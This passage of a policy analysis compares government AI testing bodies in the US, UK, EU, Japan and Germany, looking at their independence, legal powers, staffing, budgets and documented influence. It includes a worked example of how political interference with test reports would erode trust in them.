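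The events of June support the second reading. The centre knew the models better than almost anyone else in government but still had little say, because people outside it made the decisions. Kratsios had also publicly argued for a bigger budget, so at least one of the centre's new superiors seems to want it to grow.

The removal of Burns and the pause in public reports, which the critics can cite, both happened months before the move, when the centre was still formally an ordinary part of NIST. Its place in the Commerce Department hadn't protected it. If the White House could already choose the director and stop the reports, bringing the staff closer may reduce the centre's independence less than the critics fear.

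The informality is a separate and possibly worse problem, because an informal request from a White House office may leave no record. With a written chain of command, Congress at least knows whom to question if a finding changes between the laboratory and the final version. Auditors of the Vaccine Taskforce had a similar record to follow in its formal approvals.

Carpenter's theory would predict that the centre could resist if it had varied allies, and by the summer it had them. Budd and Khanna, from opposite parties, both wrote on its behalf, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give it more money and support. These allies all wanted a stronger centre, but none had much power over the White House, and their letters didn't bring back the reports.

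### Why closeness helps a buyer more than an examiner

Bingham's direct line to the Prime Minister was useful because the Vaccine Taskforce needed mainly money and quick approval from the rest of government. The Prime Minister shared her goals, and if he had wrongly convinced himself that a vaccine worked, clinical trials and an independent regulator would have exposed the mistake.

An AI testing body also needs help from government, so closeness to the head of government should be just as useful to it. It might get computers or security clearances faster, and companies may be less willing to refuse a body that is close to the president. But other people have to believe the testers' findings. A head of government who has praised a company, or wants its data centres, has a reason to prefer some findings to others, and a later trial won't necessarily expose a finding that has been softened.

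A small example shows the cost. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and that testers find it in 16 of those and miss it in 4. They give the 80 safe models clean reports. Readers then see 84 clean reports, of which 4 are wrong:

4 ÷ 84 ≈ 5%.

Now suppose that officials get half of the 16 bad reports rewritten as clean ones. Readers see 92 clean reports, of which 12 are wrong:

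12 ÷ 92 ≈ 13%.

The testers are as good as before, but a clean report is now nearly three times as likely to be about a dangerous model. Readers who merely suspect interference will discount all reports, including the honest ones, so a testing body can lose much of its value even if no findings are altered.

If officials withheld the eight reports without rewriting them, the remaining clean reports would be as reliable as before, and anyone who noticed that eight models had no report could guess why. Halting all reports is more harmful than withholding an occasional one because readers can no longer infer anything from a missing report.

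Britain offers strong evidence that a testing body can be close to political leaders without being silenced. Since moving into the Prime Minister's office, the UK institute has published an investigation of its own accident. Its directors' warning to Burnham also became public within a day, though it suited his plans. A better test would be whether the institute publishes a finding that embarrasses the Prime Minister, but outsiders might not know if such a finding had already been withheld.

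### The legal powers of the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its powers come from the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which puts duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

All such companies must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

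If the Office suspects a problem, it can first demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to tell whether the company is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access for the evaluation through the model's ordinary software interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Finally, it can require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can start the process by sending the Office a formal alert.

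A company that refuses access or breaks its duties risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In the earlier model of a company deciding whether to share, the possible fine adds a cost of refusing that doesn't depend on guesses about future legislation.

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the package took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models remain in force. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Models that were on sale before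 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Four months is too short to judge these powers. Before it can fine a company, the Commission has to gather evidence, set out its preliminary findings and consider the company's reply. The Office can also request information without announcing it, so the first uses may stay private. Its most regular source of information so far is a code of practice that most leading developers signed in 2025, though Meta refused. Signatories agree to give the Office a report on the risks of each of their most advanced models around the time of release, but reading these reports is a much weaker check than testing the models.

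Even in full use, the powers don't give the Office a general right to test every model before its release, or let it approve or reject one in advance. The Act also covers only models that a company places on the European market, so, like the minimum British law described earlier, it would probably not have applied to Mythos 5.1.

The Office isn't politically independent either. Its powers formally belong to the Commission, whose members also negotiate trade with the United States, so politicians would have as much say as engineers in any large fine on an American AI company.

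### How the Office recruits

The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. They included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators as well as technical experts, and many worked on things other than safety, such as helping European companies to use AI. The number therefore isn't comparable with the UK institute's 100 technical staff.

The Office hires under the EU's ordinary staff rules, which set fixed pay scales and normally require applicants to be citizens of an EU country. The UK institute has more freedom over both. The Office recruited many of its technology specialists as contract staff, who can usually stay in such a post for at most six years, but that is long enough for an engineer to learn how the Commission makes decisions. Few people manage this during a two-year tour of duty.

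The EU AI Office can also buy expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, covering risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors with the right skills can start much sooner than new officials. But the Office still needs staff who can judge the contractors' work, and some of the best evaluation firms also work for the companies it supervises.

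Unlike the UK institute, which has specialists but no right of access, this body has a right of access but may not have enough specialists to use it well. Without them, a company's engineers could explain away whatever inspectors find in its source code, and the power to inspect it would achieve little.

### Japan and Germany

Japan placed its institute inside an existing public agency for information technology and connected it to a wide range of ministries. The institute's first head, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan, which uses AI but doesn't build frontier models. Much of the institute's output is guidance for organisations like Sompo Japan.

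Japan AISI's framework for dealing with AI incidents, for example, starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". Japan AISI argues that ordinary plans for computer emergencies don't fit AI, because nobody may be able to see why a system made a decision. The framework therefore focuses on whether an organisation can observe what its AI is doing and contain the part that has gone wrong. A hospital that could do both might be able to switch off one malfunctioning scheduling agent instead of shutting down everything connected to it.

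Writing guidance doesn't require access to unreleased models, so no company or foreign government can stop it by withholding one. Guidance can also reach thousands of organisations that will never read a technical evaluation. But it won't warn the Japanese government early about a dangerous new ability, and it is very hard to find out how many incidents it has made less serious.

Germany has not yet decided much of the design of its planned AI institute. The digital industry association Bitkom wants it to cover only threats from frontier models, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, employment, healthcare and policing as well. The narrower mandate looks easier to staff, but the institute would then do much the same work as the UK institute and the EU AI Office, with less experience than either.

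The German institute's potential strength is its links to other public bodies. It draws on the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, and the EU AI Office can act under European law. If German testers found a serious risk, they could pass it to a body with the power to act, an option that British testers often lack. Wählisch warns that this works only if the government decides in advance which body has to act, and when. Otherwise each may reasonably assume that another is dealing with the risk. France took a related approach, linking four existing organisations without creating a new legal entity.

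### The bodies side by side

| | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Simplified exceptions to open competition, pay up to £145,000 | Direct hiring for scarce skills | Ordinary EU staff rules, mostly EU citizens | Staff inside a public IT agency |
| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year plus a $10 million loan over two years | Part of the Commission's budget | Part of a wider public budget |
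| Leadership | New director in August 2026, inside the Prime Minister's office | Acting director, informal reporting to the White House | Inside a Commission department | First head came from an insurer |
| Access | Voluntary, interrupted in 2026 | Voluntary, agreements with five developers | Can require it in an investigation | Voluntary |
| Legal power | None | None of its own | Fines, restrictions and recalls since August 2026 | None |
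| Documented influence | Changes to safeguards at two companies, widely used software, a Prime Minister's speech | Shared credit for one company's redesign | Too early to judge | Guidance whose effects are hard to trace |

The UK institute has the best record of influence in the table. It also has more money than the US centre, more staff, more freedom over pay and a better connection to its head of government, so we can't tell from the table which of these produced the record. The table may also overstate the UK institute's lead, because it includes only documented influence. The US centre does some of its work in classified settings, and a warning that reached the NSA would not appear in the table.

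The four bodies are also not independent cases. The UK and US bodies test models together, and a request from the US government can change what the UK body has access to. All four depend mostly on the same few American companies. If one of those companies shared less with governments, several of the bodies could get worse results at the same time for reasons unrelated to their design.

Changes within one body are more informative than differences between countries. The US centre had the same budget and much the same staff in the weeks before and after the White House paused its reports, so neither can explain the pause. The UK institute lost American support for early testing between August and late September 2026, although its expertise had not declined. In both cases the White House changed what a testing body could do, while the body's internal design stayed the same.

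Two similar comparisons may be possible soon. If Congress passes Obernolte's bill, the US centre's budget will double while its access to models remains voluntary. If companies then credit it with finding more flaws, that would be decent evidence that a lack of money had limited its work. In Europe, the same companies were already sending reports under the code of practice before August 2026. If those reports become more detailed, or companies start offering the Office models to test, the threat of a fine would be a likely reason, provided that companies don't also start giving the UK institute more.
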